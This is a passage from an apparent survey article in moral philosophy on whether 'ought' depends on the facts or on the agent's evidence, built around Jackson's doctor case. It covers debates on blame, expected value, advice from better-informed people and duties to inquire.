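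But he disagrees with Graham about whether wrongness is what comes in degrees. Suppose you could help others a lot, help a little or do nothing, and you will probably choose, wrongly, to help a little. Then you learn that the two helpful options may disappear through no fault of yours. If they do, you will do nothing, which will then be permissible. You will have avoided acting wrongly, but a conscientious person would be sorry to lose the options, so avoiding wrongdoing cannot be what she ultimately cares about. For the same reason, the doctor should not be relieved if a fire destroys all three drugs, even though leaving the patient untreated would then not be wrong.

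This is a good reason to follow Chappell in ranking acts as better or worse instead of as more or less wrong. Graham's explanation of why the doctor plays safe depends only on the ranking, not on the further claim that every act below the top is wrong. Mason reached a similar position from the opposite starting point when she kept "best" for the objective notion and "right" for the one that takes account of risk.

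### Does expected value at least settle who is to blame?

If an act's actual value determines whether it is wrong, perhaps its expected value determines whether the agent deserves blame. Mark Timmons suggested in a textbook on moral theory that someone who maximizes expected utility may act wrongly without deserving blame. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, turns this suggestion into a principle and tests it. The principle is that an agent is blameless if and only if no other act open to her has a higher expected utility on her evidence. Feldman counts an agent as blameless if nobody who understood her circumstances and evidence could reasonably blame her.

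The principle is right about the doctor who chooses the partial cure. It fails for another doctor, who has been drinking. He looks up the values and probabilities of the outcomes of two treatments and starts to calculate, but he keeps making mistakes. In frustration he reaches into a drawer of free samples and hands over the first bottle he finds. By luck, it contains the treatment that maximizes expected utility on the evidence in his manuals. The principle implies that he is blameless, but he is plainly to blame.

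Feldman's next doctor looks everything up and does each calculation twice, but a burst of solar radiation has disturbed his pocket calculator, which shows the wrong treatment as having the highest expected utility. He prescribes it, and the patient happens to recover completely. The principle implies that the doctor is to blame, even though he did everything responsibly. A defender might say that the number on the display is part of his evidence, so his total evidence favoured the treatment he chose. Feldman's principle rules out this defence, because he takes the expected utility of an act on a body of evidence to be a fact that a careful person can get wrong.

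The obvious repair is to make blame depend on what the agent believes about expected utility, which gives the right result for the careful doctor but the wrong one in two other cases. In the first, a young man asks his rabbi about a small question of religious observance and follows the advice. He would be to blame on this view because he has no beliefs about expected utility and may never have heard of it, yet he has done nothing to deserve reproach. In the second, a person who knows that he calculates badly considers a few dozen options carelessly and goes ahead with one, although several wise advisers warn him that it is too risky. The results are horrible. He would be excused on this view because he believed that his choice maximized expected utility. He was right by accident, but he is still to blame.

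Feldman discusses a graded principle, conjectured by Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies, that a person is to blame for a wrong act to the extent that another act was better by her own estimates of the chances. In the doctor's case, with the values used here, a gamble falls 65 short of the partial cure and no treatment falls 40 short, so gambling would be the more blameworthy choice, which sounds right. But the drunk doctor's treatment may have been the best one by this test too, so the conjecture doesn't account for what he did wrong.

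Whether someone is to blame seems to depend largely on how she came to her choice, which no measure of the chosen act can capture. Feldman accordingly thinks that different methods can keep people blameless in different situations. It may be enough to consult an expert, follow conventional morality, or toss a coin when little is at stake. Calculating expected utility is occasionally the thing to do, for instance when a doctor has few options, good records of past treatments and several days to spare. (Feldman doubts that people can often carry out the calculation at all.)

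These cases matter for the argument over objectivism because prospectivists need blameless wrongdoing too. If the careful doctor's evidence really favoured the other treatment, he acted wrongly by the prospectivist's standard but is not to blame. Prospectivists who accept Feldman's description of the case can hardly object that Moore separates wrongness from blame. They can object only that he has to do so more often, and in cases like Jackson's, where the agent knows beforehand that the act will be wrong by Moore's standard.

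### Excused or justified?

Moore's paradox also has a converse, since he allowed that a person can be blameworthy for doing what is right. Simon-Pierre Chevarie-Cossette denies this in *Blameworthiness Implies ‘Ought not’* (2024). He holds that if someone is blameworthy for an act, she ought not to have done it.

One of his arguments is that it makes little sense to tell people both that they did everything they had to do and that you blame them for it. Another comes from the defences people offer when accused. Someone who gives a justification argues that she did nothing wrong, while someone who gives an excuse admits a wrong but points out that she meant no harm or lacked full control. If people could be blameworthy for doing what they ought, showing that they did the right thing would never be enough to clear them. They would also need an excuse, which seems absurd.

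The principle fails if "ought" depends on all the facts. Chevarie-Cossette imagines Eliot, whose child has a dreadful disease. All his evidence indicates that only the hospital north of town can treat it, but in fact only the one to the south can. If Eliot drives south on a whim, objectivists will usually say that he did what he ought to do, but he is surely to blame. Chevarie-Cossette concludes that the "ought" in his principle must be relative to the agent's evidence, and in that sense Eliot ought to have driven north.

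Some prospectivists reject the principle even on that reading. Zimmerman thinks people can be to blame for doing what they ought to do if they believe it is wrong. Chevarie-Cossette replies by distinguishing mistakes about the facts from mistakes about morality. A husband who gives his wife a cure that he thinks is poison is certainly to blame, but his evidence presumably counted against giving it to her, so he ought not to have done so. Huckleberry Finn, who believes he is wrong not to return the runaway slave Jim, is mistaken about morality, not the facts. He does what he ought to do, and Chevarie-Cossette sees no reason to blame him.

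He also argues that objectivists cannot account for the duty not to be reckless. An act is reckless only because the agent does not know how it will turn out. If her ignorance does not affect what she ought to do, then a journalist who publishes an unchecked story that happens to be true has violated no duty. An objectivist can accept this and still blame the journalist for carelessness, but under ordinary professional ethics, journalists have a duty to check a story whether or not it turns out to be true.

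Davide Fassio (2022) proposed a more moderate objectivism, on which any fact can bear on what a person ought to do, including the fact that her evidence is limited. On this view, Eliot ought to drive north, because driving south would be reckless. Chevarie-Cossette objects with the case of Kathrin, who is in Eliot's position except that, unknown to her, her child will die unless treated very soon at the southern hospital. If the hidden facts count as well as the recklessness, they could in principle outweigh it, so that Kathrin ought to go south and Eliot north. But nothing that either parent knows could explain this difference. Moderate objectivists also give up one of the usual arguments for objectivism, that a well-informed adviser would send Eliot south.

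The dispute is about whether the doctor has an excuse or a justification for giving the partial cure. An objectivist has to say she has an excuse, since on that view she acted wrongly. Chevarie-Cossette recommends a finer distinction from legal philosophy. A person may deny breaking any moral norm, admit breaking one but argue that she was right to do so, or admit acting wrongly and offer an excuse. A passer-by who breaks down a door to put out a fire gives the second response. He thinks someone who chooses the safe option in a Jackson case does too. She owes an explanation to those she did not fully help, and that explanation justifies what she did.

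This fits the doctor better. People normally excuse conduct they hope will not happen again, but the doctor would give the partial cure again on the same evidence and would teach her students to do so. Objectivists can say that she commits a wrong that a conscientious person would choose, but such a wrong has most of the features of a justified act. Chevarie-Cossette does not claim to have refuted them. He suggests that they can keep an objective "ought" as the main one and still accept his principle, provided they recognise a secondary "ought" that depends on the agent's evidence.

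### Can anyone do what is best?

Another objection relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Frances Howard-Snyder (1997) argues that objective consequentialism requires people to do what they cannot. She compares producing the best consequences with beating the chess champion Anatoly Karpov. She can make each move in many possible series of moves, at least one of which would beat him, but she still can't beat him. Similarly, a doctor with a thousand unlabelled bottles, one of which contains the cure, could pick up any of them, but we would not ordinarily say that she could cure her patient.

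In reply, Erik Carlson doubted that people are unable to produce the best consequences. He argued that even if they are unable in some sense, objective consequentialism does not require them to do so in that sense. It requires the doctor to hand over one particular bottle, and she can do that. Mozaffar Qizilbash (1999), commenting on Howard-Snyder's paper, thought that she had not taken this kind of defence seriously enough. But he also thought that the principle that "ought" implies "can" is a problem for objective consequentialism even when it is restricted to acts people can perform, and for a similarly restricted subjective version. One possible reason is that if not knowing which bottle to choose leaves the doctor unable to cure her patient, then not knowing how to work out expected values might leave her unable to maximize them.

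Howard-Snyder defended her argument in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999). Vuko Andrić later agreed with the objectivists' conclusion but criticized Carlson's way of reaching it. He points out that whether Howard-Snyder's argument succeeds depends on what abilities are and how practical know-how relates to knowledge of facts. The doctor lacks the ability to cure her patient if that ability requires knowing which drug will work, but she has it if all it requires is that some act within her power would cure him. Objectivists can reasonably take the second view, since their theory concerns the acts themselves and not the descriptions under which the doctor would like to perform them.

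That reply has a drawback, however, which Eric Wiland describes in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* (2005). He argues that whatever you do, you could almost certainly have done something else with even better consequences, so objective consequentialism implies that we almost never act rightly. The doctor could press the keys on a keyboard in any order, and some order would spell out the formula for a safe and complete cure, with instructions for making it. If typing that sequence counts as an act open to her, then both gambles are wrong however they turn out, and so is nearly everything else she has ever done.

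Graham's grades of wrongness make Wiland's conclusion easier to accept, because a wrong act could still be among the best that anyone could hope for. But then we learn almost nothing about an act from the fact that it is wrong, and all the useful information is in how far it falls short. Wiland's argument is therefore another reason to prefer Chappell's ranking of acts as better or worse.

### The new miners puzzle

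Daniel Muñoz and Jack Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* that the objective "ought" can lack authority even when an agent knows what it requires. This challenges an objectivist who concedes only that the doctor cannot use it when she doesn't know what it requires. Muñoz and Spencer use a version of Parfit's miners case with two shafts. A hundred miners are in shaft A, and shaft B is empty, but you think they are equally likely to be in either. If you block the shaft they are in, you save them all. If you block the other, they all drown. If you block neither, ten die. You should block neither, since saving 90 for certain is better than an even chance of saving all 100.

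The puzzle comes from adding two plausible principles to the case:

1. If you know that you objectively ought to do something, then you subjectively ought to do it.
2. If you objectively ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then you objectively ought to do the other as well. If you ought to go to Paris, for example, you ought to go to France.

One of the two shafts is the one you objectively ought to block, though you can't tell whether it is A or B. Since blocking either one entails blocking a shaft, the second principle implies that you objectively ought to block a shaft, and you can know this for certain. The first principle then implies that you subjectively ought to block a shaft, which is false. The same reasoning shows the doctor that she objectively ought to give one of the two gambles, but she should ignore this.

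Muñoz and Spencer give up the first principle. They consider limiting it to fully specific acts, such as blocking shaft A, but that makes it too weak. In another of their cases, a hundred climbers are stuck in one of two caves, and you must decide where to send the rescue team first and whether to send snowmobiles. The snowmobiles will save ten extra lives wherever the team goes first. You should obviously send them, even though you don't know which complete plan is best. They suggest this is because sending the snowmobiles makes the outcome better whatever else you choose, whereas blocking a shaft may save everyone or no one. You are guided by what you know about value, and the objective "ought" adds no authority of its own.

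Chappell rejects the second principle instead. In his view, whether you objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which one you would block. If you would choose the empty one, blocking a shaft would kill everybody, and there is no sense in which you ought to do that. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter had described a similar failure in the case of Professor Procrastinate. The best thing he could do is accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, which would be worse than declining, so they held that he ought not to accept.

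Muñoz and Spencer answer that the professor's trouble would remain if he knew everything, while someone who knew where the miners were would block the right shaft. They think that you objectively ought to block a shaft, since the objective "ought" sets ignorance aside. Chappell replies that giving people this knowledge changes what they would do, so it is a poor test of what they ought to do without it. His reply looks right for a consequentialist who judges by actual value. If the doctor would pick the lethal drug, then giving one of the gambles has an actual value of −100, and objectivism does not imply that she ought to do it.

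## Whose beliefs or evidence should set the probabilities?

Prospectivists tell the doctor to give the partial cure because each gamble is as likely to kill her patient as to cure him. So far it has hardly mattered whether "likely" referred to her confidence or her evidence, since the two agreed. When they disagree, "expected value" refers to several quantities, and the treatment that maximizes one may not maximize another.

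Oddie and Menzies (1992), in *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value*, distinguished a form of prospectivism that uses subjective probabilities from one that uses objective probabilities. Expected value can also be calculated from the agent's best estimate of the objective probabilities. Each of these three quantities is a sum (Σ) over an act's possible outcomes, but the weights differ:

- Σ Cr(O | A) × V(O), where Cr is the agent's credence that outcome O will follow if she does A
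- Σ Ch(O | A) × V(O), where Ch is the objective chance that O will follow
- Σ Est(O | A) × V(O), where Est is the agent's best estimate of that chance

She forms the estimate by averaging the possible values of the true chance, giving more weight to those her evidence supports more strongly.

Suppose a new drug for John's skin complaint cures most patients completely (50) but kills the rest (−100), and it is a matter of chance which happens to a given patient. The partial cure is still worth 40. If p is the probability of a cure, the new drug has an expected value of 150p − 100. The estimated chance of a cure is 0.95 from one trial and 0.85 from another. The doctor has no reason to trust one trial more than the other, so her best estimate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.90. The actual chance is 0.95. But the doctor is an optimist and feels 98 per cent sure that the drug will cure John.

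| Source of the probability | Probability of a cure | Expected value of the new drug | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 0.98 | 47 | new drug |
| The true chance | 0.95 | 42.5 | new drug |
| Her best estimate of the chance | 0.90 | 35 | partial cure |

Her credence and the true chance favour the same drug only by luck. If the less favourable trial had been accurate, the drug's chance-weighted value would have been 27.5. If John turns out to be one of the unlucky patients, the drug's actual value is −100, even though all three expected values were positive.

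Someone can be 98 per cent sure of a cure while thinking its chance is at most 95 per cent, though this may seem odd. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, distinguished credence from chance but connected them with a principle. Roughly, your confidence in an outcome should equal your estimate of its chance, unless you have special information about how things will turn out. A doctor who followed this principle would be 90 per cent confident, and the formulas that use credence and estimated chance would agree. They give different results when her confidence doesn't fit her evidence, so choosing between them means deciding whether such mistakes should affect what she ought to do.

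Using chances raises another difficulty, because the doctor may not know them. Oddie and Menzies took maximizing chance-weighted value to be the ideal for a moral agent. But suppose one drug has a 0.99 chance of curing John, another has a 0.99 chance of killing him, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. Their chance-weighted values are 48.5 and −98.5 respectively. She knows that one of the two drugs beats the partial cure by this standard, but she should still give the partial cure. Jackson's argument against actual value therefore applies to chances as well, and the doctor needs something she can estimate from the information she has.

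### Beliefs, probabilities and values

Mason lists three things about an agent that a theory can either take as they are or idealize: her beliefs about her situation, the probabilities she assigns, and her values. A doctor might overlook a drug in the cupboard, put too much trust in one trial, or care too little whether her patient dies. For beliefs, probabilities and values alike, a theory can use what the agent actually has, what it would be reasonable for her to have, or what is correct.

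| | Beliefs about the situation | Probabilities | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full subjectivism | her own | her own | her own |
| Jackson | her own | reasonable | correct |
| Mason | reasonable | reasonable | reasonable |
| Zimmerman | those her evidence supports | those her evidence supports | those her evidence supports |

Jackson's place in the table is partly a guess. He says he uses the agent's actual beliefs and the true ranking of outcomes, but Mason is not certain whether Jackson's "subjective probability function" contains the probabilities the agent assigns or those she would rationally assign given her beliefs.

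She asks for reasonable beliefs, not perfectly rational ones, because perfect rationality is too much to demand of real people. A perfectly rational agent would also never get into many of the situations real people face, so it may make no sense to ask what such an agent would do in them. A reasonable agent only has to be good enough at judging facts, probabilities and values.

Zimmerman's view is the most controversial in the last column, because he treats evidence about value the same way as evidence about facts. Clayton Littlejohn, in a critical notice of Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty*, imagines a father choosing between two vaccines for his daughter. Both protect against cervical cancer, and one also protects against a sexually transmitted virus. The father counts this extra protection as a drawback, because he wants the risk of disease to deter her from sex before marriage. If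 his evidence about what matters is as distorted as his opinions, the inferior vaccine might have the higher expectable value for him. Littlejohn thinks the man plainly fails to do what he should as a father. The doctor's case does not support excusing this sort of ignorance, since she knows how bad it would be to kill her patient.

Jackson can condemn the father by appealing to correct values. Mason can condemn him if no reasonable person would share his values, though she allows that what counts as reasonable may vary between times and cultures.

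Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, doubts that the dispute should be framed in terms of value. Zimmerman defines objectivism as the view that people ought to do what is actually best in terms of whatever matters morally. But if a utilitarian holds that expected pleasure is what matters morally, her theory tells people to do what is actually best by that measure, so it counts as objectivist even though it makes ignorance relevant. Kiesewetter prefers to say that evidence acts as a filter on reasons. The fact that a certain drug is the cure gives the doctor a reason to prescribe it only if that fact is in her evidence. Her evidence does include the fact that each gamble carries an even risk of death, which is a strong reason against both. A consequentialist reaches the same verdict on the doctor either way, but Kiesewetter's version also suits people who don't think rightness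 is a matter of maximizing anything.

### The sincere fanatic

Full subjectivism has few defenders, partly because Ross chose the less plausible of two ways to make rightness depend on the agent's thoughts. As Zimmerman (2007) explains in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Ross said that an act is right if the agent thinks it best. He could have said that an act is right if it would be best supposing the facts were as the agent takes them to be. Ross's version implies that a fanatic who murders people because he thinks their lives are worthless does his duty. The version he rejected implies that the fanatic acts wrongly, since he is mistaken about morality and not about the facts.

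Zimmerman lists several objections to Ross's view. It makes any act right, however vile, if the agent believes it is best. It implies that someone who has no belief about what is best has no obligations. Nobody who knew the view was true could be mistaken about her obligations, except by reasoning badly. The view can also oblige someone who is about to faint, but doesn't know it, to do something she is unable to do. Mason adds that the view is useless to people who are unsure about morality. If I can't decide whether keeping a promise matters more than doing good, it doesn't help to hear that I should do whatever I think is right.

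Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, defends subjectivism against most of these charges. He compares the fanatic to a man who believes, against his evidence, that vaccines are dangerous, and who urges other parents to refuse them. Spelman says it would be immoral for the man to keep quiet given what he believes, and that if he has done anything wrong, it was in how he formed his beliefs. The same could be true of Hitler, if he sincerely thought mass murder was best. Spelman adds that anyone contemplating mass murder should notice that he might be terribly mistaken, and should hedge. If a murderer had formed his beliefs responsibly and saw no need to hedge, Spelman accepts that he did nothing morally wrong, though his act may have been far from best. He thinks such cases are so rare that we should not trust our intuitions about them.

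In reply to the other objections, Spelman doubts that people can avoid having beliefs about what is best as easily as Zimmerman supposes. He also adds a requirement that the agent be able to perform the act. Prospectivists need a similar requirement, because evidence about people's abilities can also be misleading.

Saying that the fanatic acted wrongly earlier, when he formed his beliefs, doesn't solve the problem. For a subjectivist, the duty to form beliefs carefully must itself depend on what the agent believes. Spelman replies that nearly everyone thinks people should form their beliefs carefully. But a fanatic who regards doubt as a weakness, the person who most needs this duty, would not have it.

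A consequentialist can avoid the worst of this by combining the agent's own credences with correct values. The murderer's opinion that his victims' lives are worthless then does nothing to justify killing them. Wild beliefs about the facts remain a problem, though. If the doctor becomes certain, for no reason, that the bottle on the left contains the cure, by her own credences that gamble is worth 50 and the partial cure 40, so she ought to gamble with John's life. This seems a good reason to let evidence set the probabilities.

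### Parfit's three senses of "wrong"

Parfit thought there was no need to choose. In *On What Matters* (2011) he defined several senses of "wrong" in terms of what would be wrong for someone who knew the relevant facts:

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong were the agent to know all the morally relevant facts.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong were her beliefs about those facts true.
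- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong were she to believe what her evidence gives her decisive reason to believe, and were those beliefs true.

An example of Ross's shows that an act can be wrong in one of these senses but not the others. You borrow a book and promise to return it by Friday. You post it wrapped so badly that, on your evidence, it will probably get lost, but you feel sure that it will arrive, and it does. Posting it like that was wrong only in the evidence-relative sense. Ross at first judged such cases entirely by the facts, writing that "success and failure are the only test" of whether someone has done his duty.

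The three senses let us describe any case without contradiction, but they don't settle which one a person should act on. Zimmerman (2006) concedes in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* that his own view may not be much help either to someone who is unsure what her obligations are.

### Advice from someone who knows more

Evidence-relative theories are hardest to defend when somebody else has better evidence. In his 2010 article, Graham described such a case, called Promise. You have promised Kenneth to turn on a light at six o'clock, and all your evidence indicates that it is not yet six. You ask a friend what you are morally obliged to do. She knows that it is six and that you have no evidence of this. She tells you that you are obliged to turn on the light.

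Graham thinks she speaks truly. But no plausible theory that bases obligations on your beliefs or evidence implies that you had this obligation when she spoke, so he concludes that objectivism is true. He also points out that when we learn something new about a choice, we usually think we have found out what we ought to have done all along, rather than that our obligations have changed.

Zimmerman first replied that the friend says something false but may be obliged to say it, because saying it will probably have good results. Kiesewetter finds this unsatisfying, since the friend's advice doesn't seem like a justified lie. You would thank her for telling you the truth. Littlejohn adds that a well-informed adviser seems to speak truly even if she knows that nobody will listen, and so her words will have no good results to justify them.

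Mason calls Zimmerman's reply clumsy but thinks that something close to it must be right. In her view, the friend's remark is short for saying that the evidence from the friend's point of view points to turning on the light. She imagines a knowledgeable colleague walking into the doctor's office and telling the doctor to prescribe one of the gambles. Mason thinks the doctor would ask what the colleague's evidence was, and so come to have the same evidence, rather than answer "No, that is false" or simply obey.

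Doctors do talk to each other this way. But if "ought" refers to the adviser's evidence when the adviser uses it, and to the doctor's evidence when the doctor uses it, then the two are not disagreeing, because they are talking about different things. Parfit's distinctions lead to the same result if the colleague is talking about fact-relative wrongness and the doctor about evidence-relative wrongness. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane pressed this worry and have explored an account on which both speakers use "ought" in the same sense, but whether a claim about what someone ought to do is true depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. Once the doctor has heard her colleague, she can reject what she said a minute earlier as false. The drawback is that if she gave an earlier patient a partial cure and now learns which drug would have cured him, she must judge that she ought not to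 have given him the partial cure.

Spelman suggests asking about "moral obligation" instead of "ought". Suppose the doctor gives the partial cure and afterwards asks her colleague whether she violated a moral obligation. He might say that another drug would have been better, but he would hardly say yes. So when he tells her beforehand what she ought to do, he is telling her what is best, which is what she wanted to know. This explanation works well for the doctor but is less convincing in Promise, where the friend does say "morally obliged". Spelman has to say that such statements are false but seem true because they make the right recommendation.

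Kiesewetter's own solution starts from the fact that people who ask for advice are asking about a future act, and they may know more by the time they act. He holds that a fact can be a reason for an act only if the agent would have it in her evidence when the time came to act, provided that she responded properly to her reasons in the meantime. When the colleague speaks, the doctor does not yet know which drug is the cure, but she will know when she writes the prescription, because he is telling her. So what he says is true, and it answers the same question she was asking herself.

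Zimmerman later moved part of the way towards this solution. On his revised account, when the doctor asks her colleague what she ought to do, she is asking what she would be obliged to do later if they both did what they ought in the meantime. Kiesewetter objects with a case he calls Jackass, in which the colleague knows which gamble is the cure but refuses to say. The doctor knows that if he had done his duty, she would have been obliged to give the drug he named. On Zimmerman's reading, she can therefore be sure that the partial cure is not the right answer to her question. But any conscientious doctor in this position would give the partial cure, and Zimmerman himself uses this point against objectivism.

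The obvious repair is to replace "we" with "I", so that the question concerns only what the doctor will be obliged to do if she herself behaves well. Kiesewetter thinks Zimmerman's only reason to read an ordinary question in such a complicated way is his view that present obligations, even those about future acts, depend on present evidence. If Zimmerman gave up that view, he could say that the doctor is simply asking about an obligation she has now.

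This is the best of the replies, but it covers only advice that reaches the agent. An expert might watch the doctor through a soundproof window and mutter that she ought to give the drug on the left. His claim seems as true as the same claim made by a colleague in the room. On Kiesewetter's account he is wrong, since nothing he knows will reach her in time. Prospectivists can say that the expert means only that the drug on the left would be best, but objectivists can then fairly ask why they don't say the same about the colleague.

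### Why find out more?

If only the evidence a person already has counts, it may seem convenient not to look for more. As long as the doctor leaves a report identifying the lethal drug unopened, the partial cure remains the treatment with the best expected outcome, and she can keep giving it with a clear conscience. Zimmerman similarly objects that anyone who knew subjectivism was true would have no reason to inquire conscientiously into her obligations, because they would already match her beliefs.

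Expected value offers a solution, because the doctor can also choose to read the report. On her present evidence, it will probably name the cure, which she could then give safely. Reading it before she prescribes therefore has a higher expected value than giving the partial cure at once, as long as the benefit outweighs the harm of the delay. Failing to read it would be a mistake, but she would still be right to give the partial cure, given what she then knew.

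Bob fed his children a rotten hamburger without noticing the rot. What he did wrong depends on what his evidence includes. If it includes everything he could easily have noticed, he was wrong to serve the meat. If it includes only what he actually noticed, the view Zimmerman came to prefer, his mistake was cooking the meat without checking it. Don had no reason to suspect that the meat might be dangerous, so on either view he had no duty to check it.

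Holly Smith argued in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (2014) that this solution is available to consequentialists but not to everyone who bases duties on beliefs. She thinks subjective versions of deontology, on which certain kinds of act are wrong whatever their results, cannot justify requiring people to gather information before they act. For example, if a rule forbids only killing people whom the agent believes to be innocent, an executioner who avoids learning about a prisoner's trial doesn't break it. A consequentialist who uses expected value will tell him to find out, because an innocent person's death would be just as bad if he never looked into the case.

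Objectivists have the opposite problem. Suppose a blood test would show which of the two risky drugs cures John. Testing first and then giving the right drug is worth 50 minus the cost of the test, while giving the right drug immediately is worth 50. If only the facts count, the doctor ought to skip the test and give the right drug. On this view, a costly test is always wrong when the best treatment is already available, unless the test does some further good, such as helping later patients.

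The same goes for Prichard's driver. If the main road is in fact empty, slowing down only costs her time.

Objectivists can say, as Graham does about the partial cure, that testing and slowing down are minor wrongs that a conscientious person commits to avoid risking much worse ones. But precautions are common, unlike the doctor's case, which was meant to be unusual. On this view, a hospital that required a blood test before every dangerous prescription would make its doctors act wrongly almost every day.

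Julia Driver argues that we need the objective "ought" to explain why it would be better for the doctor to have more information. Mason replies that goodness already explains this, since a better-informed doctor can bring about a better outcome. The explanation doesn't require us to say that she was acting wrongly before she was informed.

Kiesewetter's account of advice also applies to tests. Suppose that on Monday the doctor has decisive reason to order a test that will identify the cure by Tuesday. Then it is already true on Monday that she ought to give that drug on Tuesday, although she can't yet tell which one it is. If she forgets to order the test, on Tuesday she ought to give the partial cure, because she still can't tell the gambles apart.

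## Does the argument for expected value also count against expected value?

The doctor cannot tell which of the gambles is the cure, but she can easily work out that the partial cure has the highest expected value. Many people facing risky choices cannot do this, because they lack the probabilities, or the time or skill to calculate with them. In 2011 Holly Smith used a case of this kind to turn Zimmerman's argument for prospectivism against prospectivism.

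### Harry's case

Harry is a doctor whose patient, Renee, has a moderately serious tremor. He can leave it untreated or prescribe one of two treatments, F and G. Whatever he does, the tremor may disappear (a value of 10) or continue (−10), and Renee may also lose the use of a limb. Harry knows the possible outcomes and how bad each would be, but he cannot estimate how likely each one is. Then a reliable senior colleague tells him that leaving Renee untreated would not maximize expected value.

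| | Tremor | Possible injury | Worst total | Highest expected value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10 or −10 | right foot (−20) | −30 | no |
| Treatment F | 10 or −10 | left hand (−100) | −110 | unknown |
| Treatment G | 10 or −10 | right hand (−150) | −160 | unknown |

Harry now knows that either F or G has the highest expected value, but not which. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would leave Renee untreated, even knowing that this is wrong by the expected-value standard, rather than risk her losing the use of a hand.

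To make the colleague's remark believable, Smith suggests probabilities the colleague might have in mind. Without treatment, Renee has a one-in-five chance of recovering from the tremor and a nine-in-ten chance of losing the use of her foot, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−20) = −24. With F, she has a nine-in-ten chance of recovering and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the use of her hand, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.01 × (−100) = 7. On these figures, Harry's caution is bad for Renee. But he doesn't have the figures, and his colleague's remark could also be true if G were excellent and F terrible. An option's expected value always lies between the values of its worst and best possible outcomes. Harry can therefore fall short of the highest expected value by at most 40 if he leaves Renee untreated, but by as much as 120 if he chooses F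 and 170 if he chooses G.

Smith can use Zimmerman's argument against prospectivism. If prospectivism were true, Harry would know that leaving Renee untreated was wrong, yet a conscientious doctor would still leave her untreated. If, as Zimmerman assumes, conscientious people never deliberately do what they believe to be wrong, then prospectivism is false.

The argument seems to support maximin (Smith calls it "minimax") instead of expected value. Maximin favours the option with the least bad worst case. But applying maximin also requires information. Another doctor might not know the worst that each treatment could do, but know that one has a long record without a death. Even if a colleague told her that maximin favours a different treatment, she might sensibly choose the one with that record. Any standard that requires information seems open to the same objection, based on a standard that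 reflects the same values but requires less information.

Smith calls it a "wild conclusion" that maximin is the true account of obligation. She faults the argument, not expected value, since reasoning that would rule out one standard after another can't establish any of them. Mason's argument from goodness is unaffected because it doesn't rely on what conscientious people do. Jackson's argument from guidance is more vulnerable, since expected value guides Harry no more than actual value guides the doctor.

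The pattern has limits. Kiesewetter points out that a Jackson case needs a middling option, so it works only against standards that come in degrees. If acts are right when they conform to a certain rule and wrong when they don't, no act is nearly right, so there is no middling option. Consequentialists can't avoid Jackson cases this way, because outcomes can be better or worse by any amount.

### Having the evidence but not the answer

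Harry's colleague, who knows the probabilities that Harry doesn't, may not have told him anything about what he ought to do. Mason argues that if expected value depends on the agent's own beliefs, the colleague has reported only what is best given the colleague's beliefs. Leaving Renee untreated can still be best given Harry's. Jackson's theory, which uses the agent's actual beliefs, therefore seems to survive.

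On Mason's theory, an agent should not always choose the option with the highest expected value on the agent's evidence, and Mason constructs a case to show why. A doctor has three treatments. One will probably cost her patient a foot, and of the other two, one cures and one kills. Her evidence shows which is the cure, but only a more reasonable doctor would be able to see it. She knows all this, so she knows that one of the two gambles has the highest expected value on her evidence. But she can't tell which one, so the knowledge is useless to her, and there is a clear sense in which she should not gamble.

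In his critical notice of Zimmerman, Littlejohn gives an example in which a doctor is missing only some arithmetic. The doctor's patient will feel very ill for a few days if untreated (a value of −100) and much better with an ordinary drug (40). The doctor's old statistics professor brings two more drugs, one that cures quickly (80) and one that kills slowly (−200). He will say which is the cure if the doctor can answer a question. Of a batch of widgets, 40 per cent come from Alphatown, where 3 per cent are defective, and 60 per cent from Betaville, where 6 per cent are. What is the probability that a defective widget came from Betaville? If the doctor gets it wrong, the professor will choose at random, with even odds, whether to tell the truth. The doctor answers 75 per cent, and the professor names a drug.

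The answer is right, because 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 of all the widgets are both defective and from Betaville, and 0.048 of all the widgets are defective. In standard probability theory, a mathematical truth has probability 1 whatever the evidence. So, given the doctor's evidence, it is certain that the professor told the truth, and the drug the professor named has an expected value of 80. Littlejohn, who says he is no mathematician, thinks it would be crazy for someone like him to give that drug.

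Suppose instead that we count the doctor's doubts about the sum. If q is the doctor's confidence in the answer, the probability that the professor named the cure is q + (1 − q)/2, and the expected value of that drug is 140q − 60. This exceeds 40 only if q is above about 0.71. A doctor who is 60 per cent sure should therefore give the ordinary drug, which seems right. But a doctor who is 95 per cent sure should gamble even if they are hopeless at sums, and that doesn't seem right. Littlejohn raises this worry about overconfidence. It would help to replace the doctor's confidence with their track record at such sums, but as he says, many of us have little evidence about how reliable we are.

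The same problem arises whenever time to calculate is limited. Imagine a hospital program that has a minute to choose among a million treatment plans and evaluates a thousand. If the best plan is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the program has missed it. Recommending the best plan found so far may still be sensible, since an unexamined one might kill the patient. Occasionally the program might have a proof that a better plan exists without having found one, which would make this a full Jackson case. But as Smith argued about the doctor who was almost certain of objectivism, it is hard to see why the difference between 99.9 per cent and certainty should matter.

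Prospectivists may reply that calculation uses time and resources, so stopping after a minute can maximize expected value. That justifies stopping, but it doesn't make the recommended plan the best by the same standard. The hospital could carry out the missed plan just as easily, and that plan has higher expected value given the data already in the program. Faster computers would let the program examine more plans, though for some problems the number of steps grows too quickly for speed to help much.

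### Zimmerman's two answers

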